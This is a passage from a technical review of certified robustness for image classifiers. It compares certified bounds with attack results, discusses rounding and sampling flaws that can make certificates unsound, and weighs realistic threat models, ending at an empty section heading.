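When both methods used the same total number of noisy copies, ordinary smoothing gave a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness than localized smoothing over most of the range. Localized smoothing was better only for some of the more accurate models. It has to divide its copies among 15 patterns, and Schuchardt and colleagues conclude that their segmentation network was local enough to benefit, but not enough to make up for having fewer copies per pattern.

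### When the labels depend on the whole image

When every label of an image classifier depends on the whole image, a collective certificate helps only if it has other information about which labels one attack can change together. A patch provides this information because it has a location. Location-aware certification is in effect a collective certificate that limits the attacker to one location, and it works even though the network has no locality. It does not help with labels that the double-masking check flags at every location.

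Against l2-bounded perturbations, collective certificates based on locality would help only if different labels relied on different regions and the certificate accounted for this. Localized smoothing could do so in principle, but the noise is harder to choose in multi-label classification than in segmentation. In segmentation, each output belongs to a pixel with a known position, and it is reasonable to assume that nearby pixels matter most. The label "dog" has no fixed position, so the defender does not know in advance which region should get less noise. If the defense located the dog first and then chose the noise, the attacker might be able to make the locating step fail, so the certificate would have to cover that step too.

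The joint terms in MultiGuard, by Jia and colleagues, rely on the fixed number of labels that the base classifier outputs for each noisy copy, so they do not need locality. PatchDEMUX has no such fixed total because it applies a threshold to each label independently.

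## How far certified bounds lie below the results of attacks

Treating the labels jointly raises a certified score, but the bound can still lie far below the lowest score that any attack achieves. In studies of several smoothed models, attacks typically needed perturbations from about 1.6 to at least 30 times as large as the certificates covered, depending on the study. These measurements help explain what causes a gap, but all of the models were single-label classifiers or regression models, so the ratios may differ for PatchDEMUX and MultiGuard.

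### Dividing the gap

The worst-case score divides the gap into two parts:

attacked − certified = (attacked − worst case) + (worst case − certified)

The worst case lies between the certified bound and the attack result, so a loose certificate or a weak attack can widen the gap. The worst case is usually unknown, but an evaluator can try tighter certificates and stronger attacks to see which narrows the gap.

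Suppose a classifier's recall is 70% under attack and its certified recall is 40%. A stronger attack lowers attacked recall to 60%, so at least 10 points of the 30-point gap came from the weakness of the original attack. A better proof raises certified recall to 45%, so at least 5 points came from the looseness of the original certificate. The cause of the remaining 15 points is still unknown. If exact verification showed that worst-case recall is 52%, the recall measured under the stronger attack would be 8 points too high and the recall certified by the better proof 7 points too low.

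Exact verification is practical mainly for small networks or small perturbations, as the verification competitions show. An evaluator can still compute the exact worst case for a small multi-label classifier and check how close the attack and the certificate come to it. However, an attack or certificate that works well on a small network may do worse on a large one.

Smoothed classifiers are harder to verify exactly, because each vote share is an average over infinitely many noisy copies. An exception is a linear classifier with two classes, which has a flat boundary between them. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing does not change its answers and that the certificate is exact. If an image lies at distance D from the boundary, a noisy copy stays on the correct side with probability Φ(D/σ), so the certified radius is

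σ × Φ⁻¹(Φ(D/σ)) = D

If an input to a linear classifier lies at distance D from the decision boundary, a perturbation slightly longer than D, aimed straight at the boundary, changes the answer. Evaluators can therefore use a linear classifier to test the code of an attack. If the attack needs a perturbation of length 1.5D, something is wrong with it. An attack that passes this test may still work poorly on a deep network.

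### Why a tight theorem can give a loose bound

The smoothing theorem gives the tightest bound that can be derived from the votes alone. Many base classifiers can produce the same votes, so the bound must hold for the least robust of them, and the one being evaluated may be much more robust.

Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, define the difference precisely for attacks of a given size:

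perfect certificate = lowest vote share that any attack can cause for this classifier

standard certificate = lowest vote share that any attack can cause for any classifier with the same votes on the original image

The actual classifier is one of those in the second definition, so the standard certificate cannot be higher than the perfect one. How much lower it is depends partly on the shape of the boundary between the classes. Ettedgui and colleagues analyse two kinds of boundary, cones and pairs of flat surfaces that meet at an angle. For both, the gap grows as the boundary becomes more sharply curved.

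In the most extreme case, the classifier predicts "dog" everywhere except on a set so thin that random noise practically never hits it. The noise in this analysis is uniform inside a ball around the image. An attack shifts the ball, and the evaluator, who knows only the predictions inside the original ball, must assume that the classifier is wrong everywhere outside it. In high dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so even a small shift moves most of the ball outside its original position. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a shift of 1% of the ball's radius leaves an overlap of only about 5%. The standard certificate then guarantees "dog" only about 5% of the votes, although the label still gets practically all of them.

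Ettedgui and colleagues prove that this shortfall approaches its maximum as the number of dimensions grows. Their theorem covers uniform noise, but MultiGuard uses Gaussian noise, so the theorem does not show how large the shortfall is for MultiGuard's certificates.

They also tested three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They had proved that when the standard certificate is tight, the correct label's vote share must fall as the noise ball grows. When they enlarged the ball slightly, the share rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images, so the certificates for those images were probably not tight. The test does not measure how much larger the certified radius could have been.

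An evaluator can tighten the bound by testing the base classifier with several kinds of noise, while the deployed classifier still uses only one. This gives more information without lowering accuracy. In theory, enough kinds of noise bring the bound as close as desired to the perfect certificate, but the number required in the general proof grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* attributes part of the gap to the slope of the network's scores. In the theorem's worst case, the score drops from 1 to 0 at the boundary. A network whose scores change at a limited rate cannot drop so suddenly, so an attack lowers its average score more slowly. In the paper's example, the score can change by at most 4 per unit of distance and σ is 0.12. The paper's formula then gives a certified radius about 18% larger than the standard one when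 the vote is nearly even.

On CIFAR-10, the adjusted bound was closer than the standard bound to the accuracy measured under attack. But the adjusted bound is not a certificate, because the search for the slopes it relies on may have missed steeper ones. The accuracy under attack is probably too high as well, since the attack did not target the smoothed classifier directly.

Multiplying the slope limits of all the layers gives a provable limit on the slope of the whole network. For a 110-layer network trained with noise, this product was about 10 billion, compared with a local estimate of 19, so it would not noticeably improve the bound. The explanation also applies only to smoothing that averages continuous scores. In MultiGuard, a label is either in the base classifier's output or not, so the value being averaged jumps from 1 to 0.

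Some of the looseness comes from the calculation, not the theorem. The algorithm that Cohen and colleagues use in practice assumes that the runner-up gets every vote the winner does not, instead of estimating the runner-up's share. If the winner has 60% of the votes and the runner-up has 10%, this assumption reduces the certified radius from 0.77σ to 0.25σ.

Sampling also reduces the certified radius. Suppose "dog" wins 900 of 1,000 votes and the evaluator needs bounds for 20 labels, as in MultiGuard's tests on PASCAL VOC. With the same allowance for error, the lower bound on the probability of "dog" is about 0.858. If all remaining votes go to one rival, the certified radius is 1.07σ, compared with 1.28σ if the probability were known to be 0.9. For single-label classifiers, *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* reduces this kind of loss by grouping unlikely classes together,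 which raises the certified score without changing the classifier. On ImageNet, only three to five bounds then have to hold at once, instead of 1,000.

### How stronger attacks narrow the gap

An attack on a smoothed classifier has to lower the average score over many noisy copies of the input, and an unsuitable objective can make the attack look much harder than it is. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) compares two objectives that look almost the same. One averages the training loss over the copies, while the other averages the scores before computing the loss.

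Suppose "dog" scores 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.01 on another, an average of 0.455. Lowering the 0.01 to 0.0001 barely changes this average, whereas lowering the 0.9 to 0.4 reduces it to 0.205. The usual loss, the negative logarithm of the score, initially averages 2.36 over the two copies. It rises to 4.66 after the first change but only to 2.76 after the second, more useful one. An attack that maximizes the average loss would therefore focus on a copy on which the classifier already misses the dog. If the attack averages the scores before taking the logarithm, the second change raises the loss more.

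Salman and colleagues report that earlier attacks, which used an unsuitable objective, were ineffective. They ran their own attack on the CIFAR-10 models of Cohen and colleagues, varying the number of noisy copies used to estimate each gradient. With one copy, it did worse than an ordinary attack on the base classifier. Adding copies strengthened the attack and narrowed the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, with no noticeable gain beyond 128 copies. An evaluator who used only one copy might have attributed the whole gap to the certificate, when part of it came from the weak attack.

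They also tried a method that needs no gradients from the network and can attack the vote itself. Its estimates are correct on average in theory, but the attack was weak in practice, probably because individual estimates varied too much.

The spread between attacks is clearest in the results of *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which uses certificates to guide an attack. At any point, the votes of the smoothed classifier determine a certified radius within which the predicted label stays the same. While the label is still the original one, the attack can step beyond this radius, because no adversarial example lies within it. Once the label has changed, the attack can move back towards the original image by almost the certified radius of the new point and still succeed.

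The table gives results for one smoothed classifier on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5. The last column shows how far the successful perturbations exceeded the certified radius.

| Attack | Images successfully attacked | Median l2 norm | Excess over certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided by certificates | 91% | 0.83 | 56% |
| Projected gradient descent | 92% | 0.92 | 72% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 98% | 3.13 | 432% |
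| AutoAttack | 94% | 4.00 | 493% |
| DeepFool | 88% | 2.44 | 504% |

The classifier is the same in every row, so the differences come almost entirely from the attacks. The attack guided by certificates shows that, on a typical image, the certificates cover at least 64% of the distance to the nearest adversarial example. With AutoAttack alone, the estimate would have been only about a sixth. AutoAttack might have done better with more tuning, but it needs so much computation that Cullen and colleagues could not try as many settings for it.

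On ImageNet, the smallest excess was 127% with σ = 0.5 and 157% with σ = 1. The attack guided by certificates achieved both, but it succeeded on only 63% and 52% of the images, respectively. The figures exclude the images on which it failed, which may have the widest gaps. Cullen and colleagues suggest that certificates become looser as the noise increases. The ImageNet results could also mean that the attack becomes weaker, since its success rate fell. On CIFAR-10, however, the excess was 56% at both noise levels.

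*Randomized Smoothing Under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) reports a much wider gap for black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees only the predicted label. Three such attacks, run on 200 ImageNet images with up to 2,000 queries per image, produced perturbations at least 30 times as large as the certified radii. Where the gradient-based attack of Cullen and colleagues succeeded, its perturbations were only 2.3 to 2.6 times the certified radius. The networks and noise levels differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the factor of 30 comes from the limits on the attacker.

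### From radii to scores

These studies mostly compare radii, and a large ratio between radii does not always mean a large gap between scores. With σ = 0.5, the ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 37% at radius 1 and 19% at radius 2. If every image could withstand perturbations twice as large as its certificate covers, the worst-case accuracy at radius 2 would be 37%, so the certified score would be 18 points too low. If certified accuracy had been almost the same at both radii, doubling the radii would have barely changed the score. The same reasoning applies to certified recall, so an evaluator who wants to compare scores needs results at several radii.

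### Three and a half times the certified radius

In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, Zhang and Frank (2026) smoothed a network that predicts the angle by which a handwritten digit has been rotated, and compared its certified radius with the radius found by attack. Their certificate guarantees that no perturbation up to a given size changes the prediction by more than 10 degrees. To find the corresponding radius under attack, they searched for the most damaging perturbation up to a chosen size, and adjusted that size until the prediction changed by 10 degrees. This took about a million runs of the network for each image.

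On 82 of 100 images, the certified radius averaged 0.146 and the radius under attack averaged 0.504. The radius under attack was on average 3.41 times the certified radius for the same image, with a median of 3.48.

Zhang and Frank excluded the other 18 images because the attack found nothing up to the search limit of 5.0. Their published averages imply a certified radius of about 0.20 for those images, so their ratios average at least about 25, and the average over all 100 images would be at least 7. Some of these images may be extremely robust, or the attack may have failed. The median is a better summary than the mean because a few failed searches affect it much less.

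According to the paper's appendix, an imperfect search may underestimate the true radius, but by the paper's definition of the radius, it would overestimate it. If the search misses a damaging perturbation of a given size, the procedure treats that size as safe and moves on to a larger one. The ratio of 3.4 is therefore more likely to overstate than understate how loose the certificate is.

Comparing two proofs also shows some of the looseness directly. With σ = 0.5, a certificate based on the average and spread of the noisy predictions gave a mean radius of 0.059 over the 100 images. Adding information about how quickly the smoothed prediction changes with the input raised the mean to 0.156. The network and the noise were the same, so most of the difference must have come from looseness in the weaker proof. With that proof, the typical ratio between attack and certificate would have been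 roughly two and a half times as large.

For two of the 82 images, the attack succeeded inside the certified radius, which a sound certificate rules out. The certified radii alone would not have revealed these failures. Zhang and Frank attribute them to sampling error. Their guarantee holds with 95% confidence for each image, and the formula behind it is only approximate when the number of noisy copies is limited.

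### Whether the better certified score identifies the better defense

Researchers often rank defenses by certified score, but this is only a lower bound on the worst-case score, so ranking by worst-case score may give a different order. One classifier certainly has the higher worst-case score if its certified score exceeds the other's attacked score under the same threat model, because each classifier's worst-case score lies between its certified and attacked scores.

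On CIFAR-10, for example, Salman and colleagues used their attack for adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered by the attack. This helped raise certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5 from 43%, for the models of Cohen and colleagues, to 58%. The new certified accuracies were even higher than the older models' accuracies under attack, so the new classifiers are more robust against l2-bounded perturbations, however wide the gaps between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

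Accuracy without an attack can replace accuracy under attack, since it is also an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. The next table shows CIFAR-10 results that Salman and colleagues collected for a different threat model, in which the attacker may change every pixel value by up to 2/255 of the brightness range.

| Method | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of a smoothed classifier | 68.2% | 86.2% |
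| Certified training by Wong and Kolter, several networks | 63.6% | 64.1% |
| Certified training by Wong and Kolter, one network | 53.9% | 68.3% |
| Certified training with interval bounds | 50.0% | 70.2% |

The group of networks by Wong and Kolter has a worst-case accuracy between 63.6% and 64.1%, so its certificate is almost tight. The smoothed classifier is still the better defense, because it is certified at 68.2%, although its gap may be much larger. A narrow gap shows that the worst-case accuracy is known precisely, but that accuracy may still be low. The guarantee for the smoothed classifier also holds only with high probability, whereas the guarantees from the other methods have no sampling error.

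Certified training, which produced the lower three rows, optimizes the proved bound, whereas adversarial training uses attacks. Optimizing the bound can favor networks that are easy to analyze. In the toy network from the first section, the score 0.5 + h1 − h2 is always 0.5, but interval bound propagation proves only that it is at least −0.5. A second network with the score 0.3 − 0.2h1 has a true minimum of 0.1, which the same method proves exactly. The second network therefore has the higher certified bound, although the first has the higher true minimum and an attack would rank the two correctly.

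Certified training could raise the first network's proved minimum from −0.5 to 0.1 by shrinking the weights on h1 and h2 from 1 to 0.4. The score would remain 0.5 for every input. In a real network, shrinking weights usually changes the outputs. Cohen and colleagues cite a report that one form of certified training regularizes networks so strongly that many weights become zero. They suggest this is why smoothing gave better certified results with the same small network at all but the smallest radii.

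Some apparent reversals occur because a study attacks one system and certifies another, as in Zhu and colleagues' study of citation graphs. Similarly, Salman and colleagues say that ordinary adversarial training gives a base classifier good accuracy under attack, but smoothing that classifier gives noticeably lower certified accuracy than training against attacks on the smoothed classifier. Neither result shows that the two scores would rank the same smoothed classifiers in opposite orders.

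Maho and colleagues come closer to a real reversal, because they attacked the smoothed classifiers. Large certified radii require strong noise and many noisy copies, but against their black-box attacks, fewer copies gave better protection and stronger noise hardly helped. They compared an ordinary network smoothed with σ = 0.15 and a network retrained on noisy images and smoothed with σ = 0.25. Both were about 12 points less accurate than the undefended network. The retrained network had larger certified radii but was no more robust under attack.

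The advantage of using fewer copies probably depends on the kind of attack. All three attacks use binary search to find a point on the boundary between two labels. With few copies, the vote near the boundary changes from one query to the next, so the search often ends in the wrong place. RayS, which relies least on this search, was also the least affected. An attacker with more queries could repeat each one and average the answers, and an attacker with access to the gradients would not need the search. Using fewer copies thus hinders these attacks without necessarily moving the adversarial examples further away.

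The finding about noise may also depend on the attack. When Cullen and colleagues doubled the noise level σ from 0.5 to 1 on CIFAR-10, the certified radius increased, and the median perturbation that their strongest attack needed also rose, from 0.83 to 1.26. The reversal that Maho and colleagues found is therefore good evidence about attackers who see only labels and have few queries, but weaker evidence about the worst case.

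Supporters of certificates can still defend choosing the classifier with the higher certified score when it is unclear which one is more robust. Suppose classifier A has a certified recall of 40% and an attacked recall of 45%, while classifier B has 30% and 65%. A later attack could lower B's recall to as low as 30%, but no attack in the threat model can lower A's below 40%. An operator who must guarantee a recall of at least 35% has to choose A, even if B would probably do better.

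Without such a requirement, the choice is less obvious. If every value in B's interval is equally likely, B's expected worst-case recall is 47.5%, which is above the highest possible value for A. But that assumption is arbitrary, and the lower values deserve more weight if the attacks on B were weak. An attack that brought B's recall below 40% would prove that A is better. Proving that B is better would require a certified recall above 45% for B, because failed attacks can't prove it, however many there are.

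## Whether the guarantee holds for the software that runs

The claim that no attack can push performance below the certified score assumes that the theorem describes the program in use. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) point out in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* that certification has a stronger meaning in computer security, where it is a proof that software does exactly what its designers intended. A robustness certificate applies to a mathematical function with exact numbers and, in smoothing, exact probabilities, whereas the program rounds its numbers and estimates the probabilities from samples.

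### Attacks as tests of soundness

If a certificate is sound, no attack within its limits can succeed. A single success therefore shows that the proof, one of its assumptions or the code is wrong. For example, Zhang and Frank traced the two successes inside the certified radius to sampling error.

A soundness test attacks the certified labels, which an evaluator who wants a low attacked score skips because no attack should be able to change them. If "person" has passed the double-masking check in the street photograph and a permitted patch still removes the label, PatchDEMUX or its code has an error.

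Failed attacks are much weaker evidence that the code is correct. On CIFAR-10, the strongest attack that Cullen and colleagues tried typically needed a perturbation 56% larger than the certified radius. If a programmer entered the wrong noise level and the code overstated every radius by 40%, that attack would still fail inside the overstated radius on a typical image, so it would not reveal the error. Testing the code on a linear classifier would, because the correct radius for a linear classifier is known exactly.

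With smoothing, even a success can be misleading, because the votes are random. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked a smoothed classifier that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They report these success rates inside the certified radius, where the allowed failure rate was 0.1% per image:

| Noise level σ | 100 votes | 10,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
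| 1 | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 8.81% | 0.38% |
| 5 | 17.00% | 2.56% |
| 7 | 21.11% | 4.79% |

Voráček and Hein (2022) could not reproduce this result in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* and suggest that it may be due to luck. The attack tried 1,000 altered versions of each image and apparently counted as successful if the correct label lost a single round of voting on any of them. Suppose the correct label's true share of the votes is 55% on every version. With 100 votes per round, it loses about 13% of the time, so it will almost certainly lose on some of the 1,000 versions by chance. With 10,000 votes per round, it practically never loses.

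The table fits this explanation because the success rates fall sharply as the number of votes increases. More votes also tend to give larger certified radii, which should make a real attack easier. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rates relate to the allowed failure probability.

To refute a two-class certificate, an evaluator should choose one altered image, then run a new vote on it and show with a confidence interval that the correct label gets less than half the votes. For MultiGuard, the evaluator would have to show with confidence intervals that fewer than e true labels are among the top k.

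### Rounding in exact verifiers

Computers store most numbers approximately, to about seven significant digits in single precision and sixteen in double precision. A program that computes a radius from a proof about real numbers can therefore return a value that is slightly too large.

This is clearest for linear classifiers, because a simple formula gives the exact distance to the boundary. Jin and colleagues computed this distance, moved the input straight towards the boundary by that amount, and then tried many perturbations that differed only in the last digits. On random linear classifiers, they found an adversarial example inside the computed radius about half the time. They attribute this to rounding, which makes the radius too large about as often as too small. For one handwritten digit, the computed radius was 333.6087764918925 and the successful perturbation had a norm of 333.6087764918924.

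Rounding also affects the computed norm of the perturbation. When Jin and colleagues replaced this norm with a guaranteed upper limit on its true value, the success rate on random classifiers fell to about 5%. On classifiers trained to distinguish pairs of digits, the highest success rate fell from 23% to 0.16%. Most of the original successes therefore depended on how the researchers measured the perturbation, but some real violations remained.

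For neural networks, Jin and colleagues first found an adversarial example, then tested whether a verifier would certify a radius equal to its distance from the original image, which a sound verifier should not do. β-CROWN, one of the methods behind the program that won the 2025 verification competition, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images for a tiny network with one hidden unit. A verifier based on mixed-integer programming wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images (15.8%) for an ordinary small network. Jin and colleagues did not repeat these tests with the guaranteed upper limit on the norm, and the rates under that stricter test may be lower.

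Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already found inputs that refute the results of a complete verifier, which is supposed to settle every problem it finishes. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gives wrong results. According to Jin and colleagues, Jia and Rinard found their counterexamples for test images whose brightness they had adjusted, so the counterexamples did not refute certificates for the original images.

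Errors of this size rarely affect a certified score. A label counts towards certified recall at R = 0.5 if its radius is at least 0.5, and an error in the thirteenth decimal place changes the count only if the radius is that close to 0.5. Jin and colleagues also report rounding errors as large as 1,000, but in an artificial example where the radius exceeds 10^16.

Subtracting a small fixed margin from every radius does not reliably fix the problem, because the error grows with the size of the numbers and the number of operations. Jin and colleagues report that they could still attack some linear classifiers after reducing the radius by 0.1. They propose rounded interval arithmetic, which stores a lower and an upper limit for every number and rounds the lower one down and the upper one up. With three digits, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334. The program then reports the lower limit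 of the radius. This method reduced the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero, but they did not test it on neural networks. Voráček and Hein note that developers of exact verifiers often account for rounding.

PatchDEMUX is less exposed to this problem because its certificate does not involve a computed radius. Once a mask covers the patch, the attacked and clean images are identical bit for bit, so rounding affects both equally. The certificate still requires the network to return the same output whenever it receives the same input, which parallel hardware does not always ensure because the order of additions can vary.

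Image preparation may also invalidate the guarantee. Jacob and colleagues resized their test images to fit the networks. In real use, a camera records the patch before the image is resized, and resizing can blend the patch into pixels just outside its edge. The assumed patch size has to include those pixels, or there may be no mask that covers the whole patch.

### Rounding in randomized smoothing

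Voráček and Hein found a more serious problem in smoothing. The proof relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby images, but on a computer the two sets of copies can consist of different numbers.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding noise of 0.0123 to a pixel value of 0.824 gives 0.8363, which the computer rounds to 0.836. Adding the same noise to a pixel value of 0 gives 0.0123. A base classifier can subtract 0.824 from the noisy value, add it back, and check whether the result has changed. Starting from 0.836, it gets 0.012 and then 0.836 again. Starting from 0.0123, it gets −0.812 after rounding and then 0.012, which differs from the starting value. The last digits provide a clue to the original pixel value, even though the noise should have hidden it.

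Voráček and Hein used this check as a one-pixel classifier with σ = 0.5. Around the pixel value 210/255, all 100,000 noisy copies passed, so the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26. The value 0 is 0.82 away, within that radius, but only 46% of the noisy copies around it passed and the classifier's answer changed.

The effect is stronger with thousands of pixels. For a two-class version of CIFAR-10, they constructed a classifier with a certified accuracy of 100% on 1,000 test images at radius 3, although each image had an adversarial example within distance 1. They warn that a company that knew the test images could construct such a classifier to obtain false certificates for a product.

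An ordinary trained network is unlikely to behave like this, and Voráček and Hein found no substantial errors in the ones they tested. They add that "a lack of a counterexample is not a proof of the correctness".

Bounding the rounding errors through the whole network would not work here, because the general upper bounds on how much a deep network can magnify them are at least about 10^30. Voráček and Hein change the noise instead. Their base classifier rounds every noisy pixel to one of a fixed set of brightness levels. They calculate the probability of each level very precisely and then use random integers to draw the levels directly. The noisy copies of all images now consist of the same levels, so the last digits no longer contain a clue about the original image. The only remaining assumption is that the software has a source of fair coin flips.

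The repair lowers the certified radius in the one-pixel example to 0.6, which is below the true distance of 0.82. For the trained CIFAR-10 networks, certified accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the standard method's at every radius tested. Certification time rose only from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds per image when all images shared the same noise, but it was 31.7 seconds with new noise for each image.

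The same repair should work for MultiGuard, because its theorem allows any base classifier, including one that rounds its input first. MultiGuard's published scores would probably change little.

Smoothing certificates also depend on sound random numbers, as Dahiya and colleagues stress, because the proof applies only to noise with the stated distribution.

### Sampling errors over a test set

Even with perfect arithmetic, each of the 500 certificates that Jia and colleagues computed may be wrong with a probability of up to 0.001. The expected number of images with a false bound is therefore up to 500 × 0.001 = 0.5, and the chance of at least one is up to

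1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

One successful attack inside the certified radius would not refute the theorem, but three would be hard to attribute to chance, since the probability of three or more false bounds is at most about 1.4%.

False bounds have little effect on the certified score. A false bound can change one image's recall by at most 1, which changes the average over 500 images by at most 0.2 percentage points. There is a more than 98% probability that no more than two images are affected, in which case MultiGuard's certified recall of 66.4% is too high by at most 0.4 points. This estimate assumes new noise for each image. If all images share the same noise, the expected number of failures stays the same, but one unlucky draw could affect many images.

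An evaluator who wants all 500 certificates to hold at once with a probability of 99.9% can divide the allowed error by 500. This lowers the highest certifiable radius only slightly, from 1.17 to 1.07 with 1,000 copies, 20 labels, k′ = k = 1 and σ = 0.5.

A larger problem can arise when the deployed program takes fewer samples than the certifier. The theorem describes an ideal smoothed classifier that uses the exact label probabilities, but a real one estimates them by counting votes. Suppose that, on an attacked image, "dog" has a label probability of 0.12, "truck" has 0.08, and only one of them can take the last place in the output. The ideal classifier always outputs "dog". If the base classifier outputs one label per copy, a program with 100 copies outputs "truck" instead almost one time in five, and a program with 1,000 copies does so about once in 400 times.

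The certificate guarantees that enough true labels stay ahead of the false ones, but not by how much. An attacker can therefore look for an input inside the certified radius where true and false labels nearly tie, so that the program's output depends on chance. In single-label smoothing, Cohen and colleagues let the program abstain when the lead is too small to be statistically clear. This prevents most wrong answers but leaves the user without a label. To guarantee recall for the program itself, the evaluator would have to require a lead large enough for the number of copies the program uses.

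### Certified scores and new images

An evaluator needs the true labels to compute certified scores for either MultiGuard or PatchDEMUX, so a camera operator cannot use those scores to determine which labels are right in the next photograph.

The theorems can still provide some information about a new image. Jia and colleagues state theirs for any given set of labels, such as the true labels, so an operator could use the predicted labels, choosing them with one batch of noisy copies and certifying them with another. If the output is "person", "bicycle" and "dog" with a certified intersection size of 2, at least two of these labels remain in the output under every permitted perturbation.

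This is useful even if someone has already attacked the image. If the attacker's perturbation has a norm of at most R, the original photograph lies within R of the image the operator received. The guarantee therefore covers the original, and the classifier's output for it must share at least two labels with its output for the received image. If all three labels pass, the attack has not changed the output.

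The proof for double masking works the same way. If the classifier gives the same answer for "dog" under all 666 pairs of masks on the received image, a permitted patch cannot have changed the defense's answer. At 31 milliseconds per run, the check would take about 21 seconds per image.

These guarantees are about stability, and a stable answer can be wrong. A classifier that misses a small dog in the original photograph may also miss it under every pair of masks. A failed check does not show that anyone attacked the image, because many clean images fail too.

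The same distinction applies to regression. Zhang and Frank criticize earlier certificates for comparing the smoothed model's output with the base model's, although only the smoothed model is in use. Their own certificate bounds how far an attack can move the smoothed model's prediction, so an operator can compute the bound without knowing the true value.

### Whether these faults favor attacks

Defenders of certificates can reply that these faults can be fixed. Voráček and Hein corrected the rounding problem in smoothing with almost no downside, and evaluators can choose the allowed sampling error in advance. Readers can also check a proof. For example, Voráček and Hein examined an integer-only smoothing method and reported that they could not verify its proof. A weak attack has no faulty line for readers to find, and the high score it produces looks the same as a robust model's score.

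The reply is a convincing reason to keep using certificates, but it exaggerates the difference between certificates and attacks. Some weak attacks can be detected, for instance when they fail even though the attacker may replace the whole image. A false certificate can also be hard to spot, since the constructed CIFAR-10 classifier's 100% certified accuracy looks like an excellent result. Jin and colleagues needed attacks to show that verifiers were accepting false radii, and Voráček and Hein showed the fault in smoothing with a counterexample. Their repair restores the guarantee for every base classifier, which no number of failed attacks could have done.

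## Attacks outside the certified limits and real-world risk

A certificate covers only the changes that its threat model allows, even if the proof, code and sampling are all correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that today's certificates may therefore provide "more security theater than actual security". They accept the theorems but worry that people who hear the word "guarantee" may drop other precautions, even though real attackers can make changes that no certificate covers and a wrong answer can also have a certificate.

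### How small the certified region is

MultiGuard's main scores are for R = 0.5, and the size of the images determines how small a change that is. Jia and colleagues trained their base classifiers with the public code of *Asymmetric Loss For Multi-Label Classification* (2020). That paper's main MS-COCO results are for images of 448 by 448 pixels, so MultiGuard probably used that size too.

Such an image consists of 448 × 448 × 3 = 602,112 numbers. If they run from 0 to 1 and the attacker spreads the perturbation evenly, each number changes by

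0.5 / √602,112 = 0.00064

This change is about 0.16 of one brightness step. An ordinary image file cannot store it, because every value is rounded to a whole step. An attacker who has to submit a file could instead change about 16,000 values, or 2.7% of them, by one step each.

Many changes that people would hardly notice are much larger than the limit. Brightening every value by one step gives a norm of 3.0, which is six times the limit and twice the largest radius that MultiGuard could certify with 1,000 noisy copies, σ = 0.5 and k = 3. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of moving a photograph sideways by one pixel. If the values of neighbouring pixels typically differ by 0.05, this shift has a norm of about 39. A good classifier will usually give the right labels after either change, because neither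 targets its weaknesses, but the certificate does not guarantee this.

Cullen and colleagues derive how much protection remains if the attacker uses a different norm from the one in the certificate. If the attacker limits the largest change to any single value, an l2 radius of R guarantees safety only for changes up to R/√d, where d is the number of values. With R = 0.5 and d = 602,112, that limit is again 0.16 of a step.

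Image size therefore matters when readers compare radii. On the 32 by 32 images of CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.43 covers every attack that changes each pixel value by at most 2/255. On a 448 by 448 image, the same protection requires a radius of 6.1.

A visible patch is far outside the l2 limit, and PatchDEMUX's guarantee covers patches only up to an assumed size. Jacob and colleagues chose 2% of the image for their main experiments, but an attacker can print a larger patch.

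### What real attackers may change

Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defenses against small perturbations used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives an image drawn at random from the data and may perturb it up to a fixed norm. They then looked for real products whose attackers would face these restrictions, and sorted possible attackers by what they can submit.

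| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A change that people cannot detect | No convincing example found |
| Any change that preserves the content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks like a real input | A disguise that gets a banned person past a face-recognition camera and the guards |
| Anything with the required content | Spam, malware, or a prohibited picture on a social network |
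| Anything at all | An image or object that unlocks a stolen phone with face recognition |

Many of these attackers would benefit from a less noticeable change, for example because the attack would take longer to discover. But if an invisible change does not work, they can make a visible one. Someone pirating a boxing match can crop the picture, for instance, because viewers don't mind.

The most common example in the literature is a stop sign altered to deceive a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it. This takes less effort than designing a subtle perturbation, works in any light and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Self-driving cars must cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind sometimes blows signs over. A classifier that resists tiny perturbations but misses unaltered signs more often would not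 be an obvious improvement. Certified defenses can have this drawback. PatchDEMUX, for example, lowers recall even when there is no attack.

Gilmer and colleagues call their scenarios sketches, and one of them, an attack on a voice assistant, depends on assumptions they admit may not hold. But pirated broadcasts, spam and malware were already common. The scenarios are therefore good evidence that attackers have easier options than small perturbations, but they do not show how often attackers choose each one. The argument depends on how easy the alternatives are, so better classifiers since 2018 have not made it obsolete.

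Many attackers can also choose which image to start from, whereas a certified score is an average over randomly chosen test images. Suppose a moderation filter has a certified recall of 99% for prohibited pictures. An attacker who needs to get only one such picture through, no matter which, can try 200 of them. Even if these resemble the test images, about two could get through without violating the certificate.

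### Wrong labels with strong certificates

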